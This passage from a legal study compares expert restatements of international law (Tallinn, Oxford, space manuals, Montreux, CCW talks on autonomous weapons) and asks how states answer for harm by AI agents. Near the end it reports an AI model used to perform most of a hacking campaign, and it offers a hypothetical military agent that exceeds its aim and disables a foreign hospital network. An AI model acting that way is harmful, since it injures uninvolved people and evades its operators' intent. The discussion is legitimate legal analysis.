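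The African Union responded by accepting the duty but limiting it. Under its position, a state must take only the measures that are feasible with its means, and its technical skills and money count in judging what it should have known. The African Union also calls for help in building capacity. Limiting the duty seems to protect African states better than rejecting it, because they are victims of cyberattacks too, and this approach follows what the courts have said about capacity. But a state with little capacity would still have to prove this to a neighbour that may already have decided to act.

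The manual helped define the duty but did much less to persuade governments that it binds them. The Dutch, Irish, Norwegian, Romanian and Swedish positions all refer to "serious adverse consequences", and Ireland cites Rule 7 directly. But governments that accept the duty usually cite the *Corfu Channel* judgment, which does not depend on the manual. Liu's *The due diligence doctrine under Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) cites one of the manual's editors as saying that some states had "pushed back" against a duty binding all states. A brief from the Peace Research Center Prague describes the international debate as still deadlocked during the coronavirus pandemic.

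Rule 6 was clear, unanimous and based on a famous judgment, but it did not end the dispute. The governments that rejected it understood it. The experts could have made the duty more precise, for instance by saying how quickly a state must act on a warning, but they might have lost support. A government can accept "feasible measures" without changing much, whereas a 48-hour deadline would require it to hire people and pass laws.

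## Other kinds of restatement: the Oxford statements, the space manuals and the Montreux Document

The Tallinn experts needed about three years for each manual, and governments still disagreed even about rules the experts had adopted unanimously, such as the one on due diligence. Other lawyers have restated the law differently. A group based at Oxford wrote very short statements, each about one kind of cyberattack. Space lawyers started a single manual and ended up with two. In 2008, seventeen governments and the Red Cross wrote the Montreux Document, a restatement of the law on private military companies. It is probably the most useful model for AI agents, because it sets out what each of several states should do about the same company.

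### Agreeing on the answer but not the reason

In May 2020, while hackers were attacking hospitals during the pandemic, Dapo Akande of Oxford and Duncan Hollis of Temple University convened a two-day online workshop sponsored by Microsoft and the Japanese government. *The Oxford Process on International Law Protections in Cyberspace* (Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict, 2022) recounts that the lawyers agreed that a state may not carry out a cyber operation that has serious consequences for another state's essential medical services. They disagreed about the legal basis for this ban, with some relying on sovereignty and others on the rule against intervention, human rights or the law of war. The organisers recorded the ban without the reasons for it.

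This was a clever way to avoid the dispute over sovereignty. A British official who denies that sovereignty is a rule and a French official who accepts that it is can both agree that a state must not shut down a foreign hospital's computers. The approach works less well in borderline cases. If hackers copy patient records but leave everything running, whether they broke the law may depend on which rule protects the hospital.

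The result, *The Oxford Statement on the International Law Protections Against Cyber Operations* targeting health care, makes seven points in fewer than 300 words. It affirms that international law applies, then sets out the ban from the workshop. States must also protect the rights to life and health of people within their jurisdiction, including when others threaten those rights by cyber means. In wartime, the parties may not use cyber operations to disrupt medical facilities and must take all feasible precautions against harming them by accident. Attacks on medical facilities can be international crimes if they meet the usual definitions. The final point preserves any other rules that apply.

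The remaining point, on due diligence, is the boldest. If a state knows, or should know, of an operation from its territory that will have "adverse consequences for health-care facilities abroad", it must take all feasible measures to prevent or stop the operation and limit the harm. The Tallinn experts required the consequences to be serious and the operation to affect another state's rights, but the Oxford statement has neither condition. Harold Koh and Brian Egan, both former legal advisers to the US State Department, signed the Oxford text, although the American government does not accept due diligence as a general obligation. The later statement on ransomware, *The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace*, is more cautious and covers only operations contrary to other states' rights.

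More than 130 international lawyers signed the health care statement and 117 signed the one on ransomware. The other three statements, on vaccine research, elections and information operations, each have more than a hundred signatories. The organisers invite workshop participants and earlier signatories to sign first, then publish the text on law blogs so that other international lawyers can add their names. A signature therefore shows less than a vote in the Tallinn group, because someone who signs after publication cannot change the text. The signatories also overlap with the Tallinn group, since Schmitt, Jensen and Huang were all members of the second group and signed the health care statement.

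The great advantage is speed. The University of Reading's *Oxford Statement on the International Law Protections Against Cyber Operations* (2020) says the first statement was submitted to the UN Security Council on 22 May, so the lawyers finished it within the month. They also learned quickly from technical experts. At a workshop on vaccine research that July, a security specialist explained that researchers might have to abandon a trial just because an intruder had entered the network holding its data. The resulting statement treats the break-in itself as harmful, although lawyers had tended to assume that looking at data does not damage it.

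The organisers point to several signs of recognition. Speakers cited the first two statements at informal Security Council meetings on cybersecurity, the UN's humanitarian office mentioned the project in a 2021 report, and discussions of the statements accompanied the release of some national positions. In none of these cases did a government adopt a statement as its own view of the law. The organisers also held workshops on software supply chains, countermeasures and due diligence, which produced reports but no statements. Supply-chain hacks often involve spying, and lawyers disagree about whether spying is lawful, so there was probably no shared view to restate.

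### One space project becomes two

McGill University launched its project on military uses of space, known as MILAMOS, in October 2016, with the University of Adelaide as a partner. The Secure World Foundation's *The Rule of Law and Military Space Activities* (2017) describes a three-year plan to cover peacetime, periods of tension and armed conflict. *The Manual of International Law Applicable to Military Uses of Outer Space* (2017), by the Adelaide lawyers Stephens and de Zwart, still presented the project as a joint effort. The partnership had ended by April 2018. The University of Adelaide's *Conflict in outer space will happen* (2018) announced a rival, the Woomera Manual, named after an Australian rocket range. The universities of Exeter and Nebraska and UNSW Canberra joined Adelaide in writing it.

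Schmitt, who left with the Woomera group, writes in his Lieber Institute essay that the split happened because he and some other members thought that others in the original group were not objective enough. He does not say which legal questions divided them. The *McGill Manual on International Law Applicable to Military Uses of Outer Space* (Jakhu and Freeland, 2022) does not explain the split. It lists Adelaide as a partner from 2016 to 2018 and describes its own process as independent, neutral, transparent and inclusive.

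The two groups may have wanted different things from a manual. McGill's begins "Conflict in outer space is not inevitable", leaves out the law of armed conflict and is meant to show how existing law restrains states from starting a war. Adelaide said in a headline that conflict would happen, and its manual covers what armed forces may do when it does. The contrast has limits, because Canada's defence department was a major funder of the McGill project. But people who want to keep war out of space and people who expect to advise a space command may well read the same vague treaty differently, even if both are honestly trying to restate it.

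The McGill group adopted 52 rules by consensus at eight full meetings over six years. Its members included lawyers from Russia and China as well as serving American and French officers. In Breaking Defense's *New legal 'manual' on peacetime military space activities could aid norms drive* (2022), Jakhu said they had agreed on principles such as non-intervention and self-defence. In the same article, an unnamed American official dismissed the manual as "the law as interpreted by academics". That is a little unfair to the officers, but the group made the criticism easier by publishing the rules without the commentary, which government lawyers need to check the reasons for a rule. The commentary was due in 2023, and *Ted Richard reviews "The Woomera Manual on the International Law"* (2025) noted that it had still not appeared by February 2025.

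Woomera's experts also met in workshops, but an editorial board did most of the work on the final rules, according to the University of Adelaide's *Drafting The Woomera Manual*. Melissa de Zwart told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Space Law*, that the manual would be useful only if governments agreed that it reflected their views. The Netherlands again hosted a consultation in The Hague, where 24 states commented on the draft in June 2022. The manual came out in 2024, four years later than planned, with 48 rules.

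The Woomera Manual's editors relied on treaties and on what states had said and done. They left some questions partly open and, unlike the Tallinn experts, did not record majority and minority opinions. The Lieber Institute's *The Woomera Manual and Military Space Activities and Operations* (2024) explains how they treated jamming, which blocks a satellite's signals. In more than 60 years no state had called the jamming of its satellite a use of force, so the editors concluded that it probably was not one, with an exception for early-warning satellites. Richard, a US Air Force lawyer, calls the results "often anticlimactic" but considers this restraint the manual's main achievement. His complaints are mostly that it neglects American positions, for instance on attacking the industries that pay for an enemy's war.

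### Who answers for a private satellite?

The difference between the manuals is easiest to see in a rule on private companies. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state bears international responsibility for national activities in space even when a private company carries them out. The state must also authorise and continually supervise the company's activities. McGill's Rule 130 repeats the provision on responsibility almost word for word.

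Suppose a satellite company disables another country's military satellite without its own government's knowledge. Under Rule 130 as written, the company's state is responsible, and the rule sets no limit on that responsibility. The Woomera Manual accepts that Article VI goes well beyond the ordinary rules of attribution, but concludes that it does not extend to the use of force or armed attack. Article VI alone would therefore not allow a company to start a war on its government's behalf. States discussed this at length in The Hague. The question is a practical one because Ukraine's armed forces depend heavily on Starlink, an American company's satellite network.

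Woomera's limit is sensible, but it is not in the text of the treaty. Although the editors tried hard not to make law, they went beyond state practice in at least one other case. One of them, David Koplow, explains in The Space Review's *The Woomera Manual on military law in space* that they considered whether a state could use a nuclear explosion to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. They had no state practice to rely on, and decided that a device used for this purpose is not a "weapon" under the treaty.

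No equivalent of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty applies to AI companies. Article VI was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States, which wanted to let them in. Experts could recommend a similar rule for AI agents, but they could not honestly restate it as existing law.

Neither space manual has had much visible effect on governments so far. Jakhu said that a UN working group on space threats had received the McGill rules. According to McGill University, the German defence ministry hosted a three-day conference on them in Berlin in June 2023. The split may have reduced the influence of both texts, since a government that dislikes a rule in one manual can look for a better rule in the other.

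### Governments restate their own duties

On 16 September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater, working for the US State Department, shot dead 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square. An order left over from the occupation protected foreign contractors from Iraqi courts. An American jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had begun talks on such companies in 2006. Government experts met several times and consulted the industry and human rights groups. On 17 September 2008, 17 states, including Afghanistan, Britain, China, Iraq and the United States, agreed on the Montreux Document, which is not legally binding. The first part restates existing obligations in 27 paragraphs, and the second lists 73 good practices, so readers can tell law from advice more easily than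 in the San Remo Manual. Because governments wrote it, the first part is also much better evidence than a text by private experts of what states believe the law requires.

The Montreux Document assigns duties to three kinds of state. The contracting state hires the private military or security company, and the territorial state is where the company works. The home state is where the company is incorporated, unless its main management is in another country, in which case that country is the home state. This meaning of "home state" is narrower than the one used for AI agents.

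Under existing law, the duties of these states overlap considerably. Each must do what is within its power to ensure that the company respects the law of war, and each must prosecute serious war crimes. The contracting state also remains bound by its own obligations when it hires a company, and it may not outsource tasks that the law of war reserves for state officials, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp. A contract does not in itself make the company's conduct attributable to the state. The Montreux Document determines attribution using tests like those in the International Law Commission's articles.

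The good practices differ more from one kind of state to another. A contracting state should check a company's record before hiring it, and write training and standards of conduct into the contract. A territorial state should license companies and control which weapons they carry. A home state should consider requiring permission to sell such services abroad, and punish companies that break the conditions of that permission.

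Almost 60 states now support the Montreux Document, along with the European Union, NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. It also changed some contracts and laws. In 2010, companies adopted an international code of conduct that builds on it, and an association in Geneva has monitored its members since 2013. The State Department then made membership in the association a condition of its main contracts for guarding diplomats. Switzerland passed a law that bans companies based there from taking a direct part in fighting abroad.

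It is much harder to establish whether the Montreux Document has made civilians safer. Russia did not join, and its Wagner Group went on to fight in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. A group of UN experts on mercenaries wanted a treaty that would ban states from outsourcing some tasks, which a document of good practices could not do.

### Speed and backing

| Text | Time taken | Who wrote it | Role of states | Uptake |
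|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford statement on health care | Weeks | Lawyers at a workshop; more than 130 signed | Japan co-sponsored the workshop | Speakers cited it at UN meetings |
| McGill Manual | Six years, rules only | About 80 experts | Some sent observers | A UN working group received it |
| Woomera Manual | About six years | Editors, with some 50 participants overall | 24 commented on a draft | Little visible so far |
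| Montreux Document | Under three years | 17 governments, with the Red Cross | States were the authors | Almost 60 states; some laws and contracts |

Governments finished sooner than either group of space experts, which is a little surprising. It helped that they were restating treaties they had already joined, that several of them were hiring private military and security companies themselves, and that they knew the result would not bind them. Switzerland and the Red Cross also did much of the preparation.

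After a serious incident involving an AI agent, lawyers could probably produce an Oxford-style statement within weeks. Van Benthem, who compiled the list of break-ins by American companies' agents, is on the Oxford team. A statement on agents that disrupt hospitals would be fairly easy to write, since most lawyers already think a state may not deliberately disrupt a hospital. The statement would be less useful when nobody intended the harm, because intent matters under some rules but not others, and the Oxford method avoids choosing a rule. Woomera's method would currently produce very little, because states have had only a short time to react to such incidents. Their silence so far can't be interpreted in the way that 60 years of silence about jamming might be.

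### Developer, operator and host

Several states may have some control over the same AI agent, as in the earlier example of an American company's model that a customer in Singapore operates on servers in Ireland. The same problem arises in space law. Jack Beard, Woomera's editor-in-chief, asked in Air & Space Forces Magazine which country is the "launching state" if Britain pays an American company to launch a satellite from Australia. Under the space treaties, a state qualifies if it procures the launch or if the launch takes place from its territory, so Britain and Australia both qualify. A 1972 convention lets the victim claim full compensation from any of the launching states. The victim therefore doesn't have to argue about which state did what, but establishing that rule took a treaty. The Montreux approach of giving each state its own tasks is more realistic for a text that cannot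 create liability.

The developer's state is the nearest equivalent of a Montreux home state. Before an agent reaches customers abroad, that state can require the developer to test the model, limit what it can do without approval and report incidents. The United States would have this role in the example. Its control weakens if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy.

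The operator's state is a looser match for a contracting state, which is itself the customer. If a Singaporean ministry ran the agent, the Montreux duties would apply almost unchanged. The ministry should choose the supplier carefully, set limits in the contract, supervise the agent and keep for officials the decisions that the law reserves for them. If the operator is a private firm, Singapore is only its regulator, but it can still question the people who gave the agent its goal and passwords, which neither of the other states can easily do.

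Ireland, as the host's state, resembles the territorial state. It can require data centres to know who rents their machines, keep records and disconnect an agent quickly after a warning. But an agent on Irish servers may do its damage in Kenya, whereas Blackwater's guards shot people in Iraq, where they were working. Iraq so had strong reason to want control over the guards, while Ireland has less reason to act quickly against the agent. Kenya has more reason to act, but it never admitted the agent and cannot switch it off. A Montreux Document for AI agents would therefore need a separate list for the injured state, which might include promptly sending the host's state a warning with enough evidence to act on.

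Much of this would have to go under good practices. The Montreux Document could rely on the Geneva Conventions, which every state has joined and which require states to ensure respect for the law of war. For most harm by AI agents in peacetime, the corresponding duty is due diligence, which is still disputed, including by the United States, where many leading developers are based. The part on existing law could probably include only modest duties, such as acting on a credible warning of serious harm, and some governments might call even those voluntary. Testing models and keeping customer records would be recommendations, though under the reasoning of the climate opinion they could still help to show what diligence requires.

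## AI in warfare: an expert manual and a treaty negotiation

Lawyers at West Point, the US Army's academy, are writing a manual on how existing law applies to AI in war. In Geneva, governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but in November 2026 they again failed to open negotiations on a treaty. Neither effort covers a company's agent that breaks into a foreign computer in peacetime. But both raise the question of whether rules written with human decisions in mind only need explaining or need additions, and experts on such agents would face the same question.

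### The Lieber Manual

Schmitt, the Tallinn director, leads the new manual with Sean Watts, a law professor at West Point. Drafting began on 15 January 2025, according to the Lieber Institute's project page, *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*. The institute has divided the work among partners, several of which have hosted workshops on particular areas of law. The US Naval War College covered maritime law, and later chemical, biological and nuclear materials. The Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy covered AI-enabled cyber operations, and Brigham Young University covered military operations other than attacks. In May 2025 the Strauss Center at the University of Texas brought in AI companies.

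Watts described the method at a workshop in Singapore in April 2026. The host, the Centre for International Law (CIL) at the National University of Singapore (NUS), published an account of it, *AI Manual Workshop*. Specialists write the drafts, editors review them and a "red team" looks for faults. Consultation with states and more international experts will follow. Watts said the project was inspired by the Tallinn Manuals and aims to record the range of reasonable legal views rather than promote one. It started with autonomous weapons and now also covers other military AI, including software that advises commanders but does not fire weapons.

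The Lieber Institute expects the project to run into 2027, while the Singapore hosts, who call it the West Point Manual, expect publication in 2028. Publication in 2028 would be about three years after the first draft, about as long as each Tallinn Manual took.

The list of partners is open to the same criticism as the first Tallinn group. Three of them belong to the American armed forces, and most of the rest are American or British universities. The Singapore workshop partly addressed this by including speakers from Cambodia, China, India, Indonesia, the Philippines and South Korea, among others. Participants asked the drafters to take account of Southeast Asian state practice so that the manual would be relevant and legitimate there. But speaking at a workshop is very different from drafting the manual, and Tallinn's organisers had at least included lawyers from China, Japan and Thailand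 in the second group.

### What it covers, and what it seems to leave out

The workshop programme, NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop* (2026), describes the manual's scope more fully than the project's page does. It lists the law of war, human rights law and the law of state responsibility, as applied to autonomous systems, decision-support tools and AI-enabled cyber capabilities. It also mentions accountability, attribution and liability for autonomous decisions "in armed conflict".

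Those last words are probably the most important limit here. The chapters on cyber operations and on operations other than attacks may cover peacetime, and some speakers in Singapore discussed it. Samuel White of the Singapore centre talked about "data poisoning", in which one state corrupts the data used to train another state's military AI, perhaps years before any war. He thought the rules on sovereignty, intervention and the use of force gave only partial guidance. Paul Lie, a lawyer at Singapore's defence ministry who spoke in a personal capacity, discussed due diligence for cyber operations that start from a state's territory. But in these examples someone intends harm. The project has announced nothing on a commercial agent that attacks a foreign system without instructions, so an incident like the one at Hugging Face appears to fall outside the manual, much as ordinary cybercrime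 fell outside the first Tallinn Manual.

The most relevant event for AI agents was a workshop on state responsibility for AI-enabled operations, which Columbia Law School hosted on 20 and 21 April 2026. The Lieber Institute has announced only that a diverse group of legal experts took part, not what they concluded.

At the Singapore discussion a few days earlier, Mun-eon Park of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses pointed out that command responsibility, the rule under which a commander can be guilty of crimes by subordinates, assumes that the subordinates are people. Drexx Laggui, a security consultant, responded with a hypothetical case in which a weapon misidentifies civilians and kills them within milliseconds. No human could have reviewed that decision in time, but investigators could still look at who bought the weapon, tested it and approved its use, and whether the override worked.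 The panel did not settle the matter, and most of the discussion concerned which person to punish. Scholars have several theories on the separate question of whether the killing counts as the state's own act.

### How much practice is there to restate?

The manual's drafters say they will take an orthodox approach, based on the sources of law listed in Article 38 of the International Court of Justice's statute. They therefore need state practice to show that a rule is customary law.

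Some state practice is detailed and public. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out American policy, under which an autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask its operator for further input. If machine learning changes how the system operates, the military must test it again. But a government might adopt all of these rules simply because its commanders want weapons they can control. Without some sign that the United States considers the rules legally required, they are weak evidence of customary law.

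Elsewhere there is less legal practice on AI. Arlina Permanasari of Universitas Trisakti told the Singapore workshop that Indonesia has no separate AI law and relies on general statutes about data and electronic transactions and on non-binding ethical guidelines. Colonel Bagus Jatmiko of the Indonesian naval staff college added that many governments in the region buy AI systems they lack the skills to audit. It is hard for those governments to develop a considered legal practice on systems they cannot inspect.

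Summits have not filled the gap. At a conference on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states present signed principles on matters such as human responsibility, clear chains of command and testing. The United States and China did not sign. The principles are not binding, so even the 35 signatures are weak evidence of what those governments think the law is.

The drafters' best material may be the record of the Geneva talks, where governments have been stating their reading of the law of war for years. The Tallinn experts had no comparable record when they began in 2009. But the Geneva record is mostly about weapons. On data poisoning, AI-enabled cyber operations or state responsibility for an AI system's errors, the manual will address questions that state practice has not yet settled. The drafters could say very little on these, as the Woomera editors often did,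 or print several competing views, as the Tallinn experts did. Watts's description of the manual's aim suggests the Tallinn approach.

### From eleven principles to a draft instrument

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They meet as a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, any of which can block a decision.

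In November 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. The most important are that the law of war applies fully to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that states should review new weapons for legality. Others deal with hacking, theft by terrorists and design risks. Another is that the weapons should not be treated as if they were people. The principles are not binding, and their only answer to the hardest question, how much control a human must keep, is that the right kind of interaction between human and machine depends on a range of factors.

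In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate elements of an "instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. During the second session of 2024 the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft, which delegations revised until the group finished its work. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), looks rather like a manual without its commentary. It bans autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the rest. States should, for example, limit where and for how long such a weapon operates and how many targets it can engage. They should also ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission and that someone can deactivate it in time.

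One paragraph of that draft comes close to due diligence. It would require states to take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations of international law relating to these weapons "by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction". A home state would therefore have duties concerning private people as well as its own army. However, the duty covers only autonomous weapons, so it wouldn't apply to a commercial agent that steals passwords.

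Negotiators struggled to the end to define an autonomous weapon. The final text defines it as a combination of weapons and other components, operating together, that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari explains that this wording is looser than that of earlier drafts, which required the components to be functionally integrated. That requirement excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. In a modern network, the sensor that finds the target, the program that checks it and the launcher that fires may change from one hour to the next. Sari thinks that equipment that is not a weapon might count as part of one merely because it could contribute to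 an attack, and might then need a legal review.

Drawing this boundary took the group years, and the result is still ambiguous. A manual on existing law does not need one.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after the chair had stopped the clock so that delegates could continue into the evening. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records mixed reactions. In den Bosch called the result monumental. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes and deleted important paragraphs at the last minute, but it still wanted to use the text as the basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch took much the same view in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

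### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

The decision on a treaty fell to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. On 29 October, 163 states had voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

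*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which openly favours a treaty, gives the best account of the argument over verbs that followed. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening the main parts of Schialer's proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and a heavily qualified sentence suggested that the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". On Friday someone proposed a "framework protocol", a term hardly anybody understood. At about two in the morning on Saturday, delegates had a text under which they would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

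The group now has two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it binds them. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted it. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, but that was not enough for a treaty mandate because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus.

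### The case for explaining existing law

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Whatever their motives, a serious legal argument supports their position.

The law of war mostly regulates what an attack does and what the people behind it knew, so it matters little whether they used a rifle or a robot. It binds states, commanders and soldiers, not weapons. Existing law therefore already covers machines with poor judgment, and it makes many uses of them unlawful, because a commander may not launch a weapon without being able to tell what it will hit. Special rules for autonomous weapons could do harm. Their definitions may be out of date within a few years, and an army could argue that its own weapon falls just outside a ban on "autonomous" weapons. Russia adds that autonomy may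 make attacks more precise. Lie, the Singaporean defence lawyer, said that in practice the difficulty is in applying the law, not in finding it.

One provision of the December draft supports this argument. It prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Suppose an army sends a drone to circle over a district for six hours and destroy any air-defence radar it detects. The district has a market, and in tests the drone has sometimes mistaken delivery vans for radar trucks. A military lawyer could already object under Additional Protocol I, which prohibits attacks whose effects an army cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) accepts that this provision and another on predictability and reliability reflect the existing ban on indiscriminate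 weapons and attacks, although the ICRC is among the strongest supporters of a new treaty.

The army will want to know how many mistaken vans are too many, and whether three hours would be acceptable when six are not. Neither the old rule nor the draft contains an answer. A manual is ideal for this because its commentary can go through such cases one at a time and give reasons.

The argument that existing law suffices has a weakness, because states have different legal obligations and a manual can report those differences but not change them. According to a United Nations transcript, on the last day of the September session Turkey's delegate accepted the mandatory paragraphs only as a reflection of obligations each state already has. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it expressly declined to acknowledge the wording as settled customary law. One paragraph covers legal reviews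 of new weapons, which parties to the Protocol must carry out under Article 36. Turkey said it would conduct these reviews in accordance with its own obligations, which may be fewer.

### The case for new rules

The opposing argument starts with the people the law addresses. Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. Its drafters in the 1970s had in mind an officer looking at a map or a pilot looking at a bridge. With an autonomous weapon, a person approves a type of target, and hours later the machine picks a specific one that the person knows nothing about. Jonathan Kwik, one of the manual's own drafters, said in Singapore that legal systems assume human intention and control, and that AI does not fit this assumption neatly. The law can still hold the officer responsible, but it does not specify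 how much the officer must know in advance about what the machine will attack. If nobody writes down a standard, each army will decide for itself, leading to the "myriad of national approaches" that Austria warned about at the September meeting.

States have added specific rules before, even where general principles already applied. In 1995, the parties to the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people, although weapons that cause unnecessary suffering were already prohibited. A year later, they required mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery to destroy or deactivate themselves. Indiscriminate attacks were already illegal, but a general duty would not have specified a design feature such as a timer.

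The clearest test of whether the draft adds to existing law is what it allows an autonomous weapon to attack. A tank is a military target by nature, while a city bus becomes one only when soldiers are using it. The ICRC worries that a weapon programmed to look for such a bus may strike after the soldiers have got off. Under the December draft, states should restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects", which the ICRC reads as targets that are military by nature. The restriction was gone by July 2026. The ICRC asked for it back, along with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, so that the text would not "merely restate" the law of war.

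Existing law lets an army attack enemy soldiers, and lets it attack the bus while soldiers are on it. Both proposals go beyond that law, so experts could not honestly include either in a restatement. Existing law already protects the passengers, because a commander who cannot know whether the soldiers are still aboard must not send the weapon. But that protection depends on a judgment in each case, often made in a hurry and examined afterwards, if at all. A complete ban on targeting buses would apply earlier, when engineers design the weapon. Whether that is worth giving up some lawful attacks is a policy choice, and experts acting in a personal capacity are poorly placed to make it.

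In September, the two sides agreed on wording about human control without resolving their disagreement. The report requires control and human judgment. Turkey stated for the record that this creates no standard beyond existing law and does not mean constant direct control. Russia considers human control important but wants each state to choose its form. A government that takes this view can agree to the report's wording without changing its practice.

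### How a manual could affect the talks

Much of the trouble in November came from disagreement over whether a new instrument would restate the law or add to it. A good manual could help. If its commentary showed what the law already requires in the case of the circling drone, delegates could accept that part quickly and spend their time on the buses. The Oxford manual of 1880 contributed to the Hague Regulations in a similar way. A manual can also cover subjects that the Geneva text does not. Pisal Chanty of the Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology argued in Singapore that the greatest risks often arise before anybody uses force, when software assesses threats and verifies targets. He thought existing law could deal with such software. The Geneva definition of an autonomous weapon excludes most of it if a human operator makes the final decision.

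The same manual could give a government a reason to avoid a treaty, because a delegate who says existing law is enough could cite several hundred pages that appear to prove it. The Tallinn practice of printing majority and minority views makes this easier, because most armies would find a respectable reading that permits what they already do. Watts has said clearly that the project is not trying to create law, but delegates from the 98 states on the campaigners' list may still suspect that its purpose is to make new law look unnecessary, partly because the lead institution belongs to the army of a state that prefers voluntary norms.

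I don't put much weight on the manual as a cause, because Russia and the United States blocked the negotiating mandate before the manual came out.

Russia has argued the opposite about cyberspace, where it wanted new rules while Western governments said existing law was enough. Governments seem to decide whether they want new rules before they look for a legal argument.

The manual is due in 2027 or 2028, just as the Geneva group has to recommend whether its instrument should be binding. Zhixiong Huang, who belonged to the second Tallinn group, told the Singapore workshop that existing law is insufficient for military AI and that states need a treaty, though he expects the major military powers to make one difficult. Governments will find it harder to cite the manual as proof that no treaty is needed if its commentary includes that view alongside the others and identifies the questions that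 existing law does not answer.

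## When a state's own AI agent does harm abroad

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Over the next ten days it found that hackers had been using Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations around the world. The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a few of them and took private data.

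Anthropic estimates in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and intervened at perhaps four to six important points in each hacking campaign. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the victims and contacted the authorities. It believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack that ran without much human intervention.

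Anthropic also said with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Its announcement includes no evidence for the link to the Chinese state, and China regularly denies sponsoring hackers. Even if Anthropic is right, "state-sponsored" is not a legal category. The hackers could have been intelligence officers, employees of a contractor or freelancers paid by an official, and a different article on attribution applies to each.

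Even if a government among the victims proved China's involvement, its claim could still be weak, because most lawyers think that spying on another state's computers does not in itself break international law. Claude's large share of the work matters much less, because people picked the targets and wanted the data. The law is harder to apply when a state's agent does something that nobody wanted.

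### A hospital nobody meant to touch

Suppose a Canadian military cyber unit deploys an AI agent to defend the army's networks. The agent is allowed to disable computers attacking those networks, including computers abroad. Hackers attack through servers in Brazil. The agent disables the servers but also brings down a hospital network in Portugal. For two days, doctors cannot open patients' records, hospitals cancel operations, and ambulances have to drive further. Nobody in Canada ordered the outage, foresaw it, or knew about it at the time.

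Portugal would first have to find out whose agent it was. In the espionage case, Anthropic could reconstruct what happened because the hackers were using its service. If the Canadian army runs its own model on its own machines, only Canada has the records. We will assume, though, that Canada admits the agent was its own.

### Tool, organ or neither

The simplest theory is that the agent is a tool of the cyber unit. The unit belongs to the army, which is a state organ, so Article 4 of the articles on state responsibility is enough to attribute the outage to Canada. Samuli Haataja defends this view in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). He argues that even if an autonomous program can pursue its goal without live instructions, people still gave it that goal and decided to use it.

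One of Haataja's examples is Mayhem, the program that won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. The entrants had to repair flaws in their own software and exploit flaws in their rivals', with no human help once the contest began. Mayhem's choices about which flaws to repair often surprised its developers. Haataja does not think such surprises affect attribution. Article 7 makes a state responsible even when its officials exceed their authority, and in his view the test is whether the official who used the program appeared to act for the state, regardless of whether the program went beyond its instructions.

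Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, agrees that a military unit's operation is attributable to its state even if the unit could not reasonably have anticipated the consequences. The consequences matter only for deciding whether the state broke a rule.

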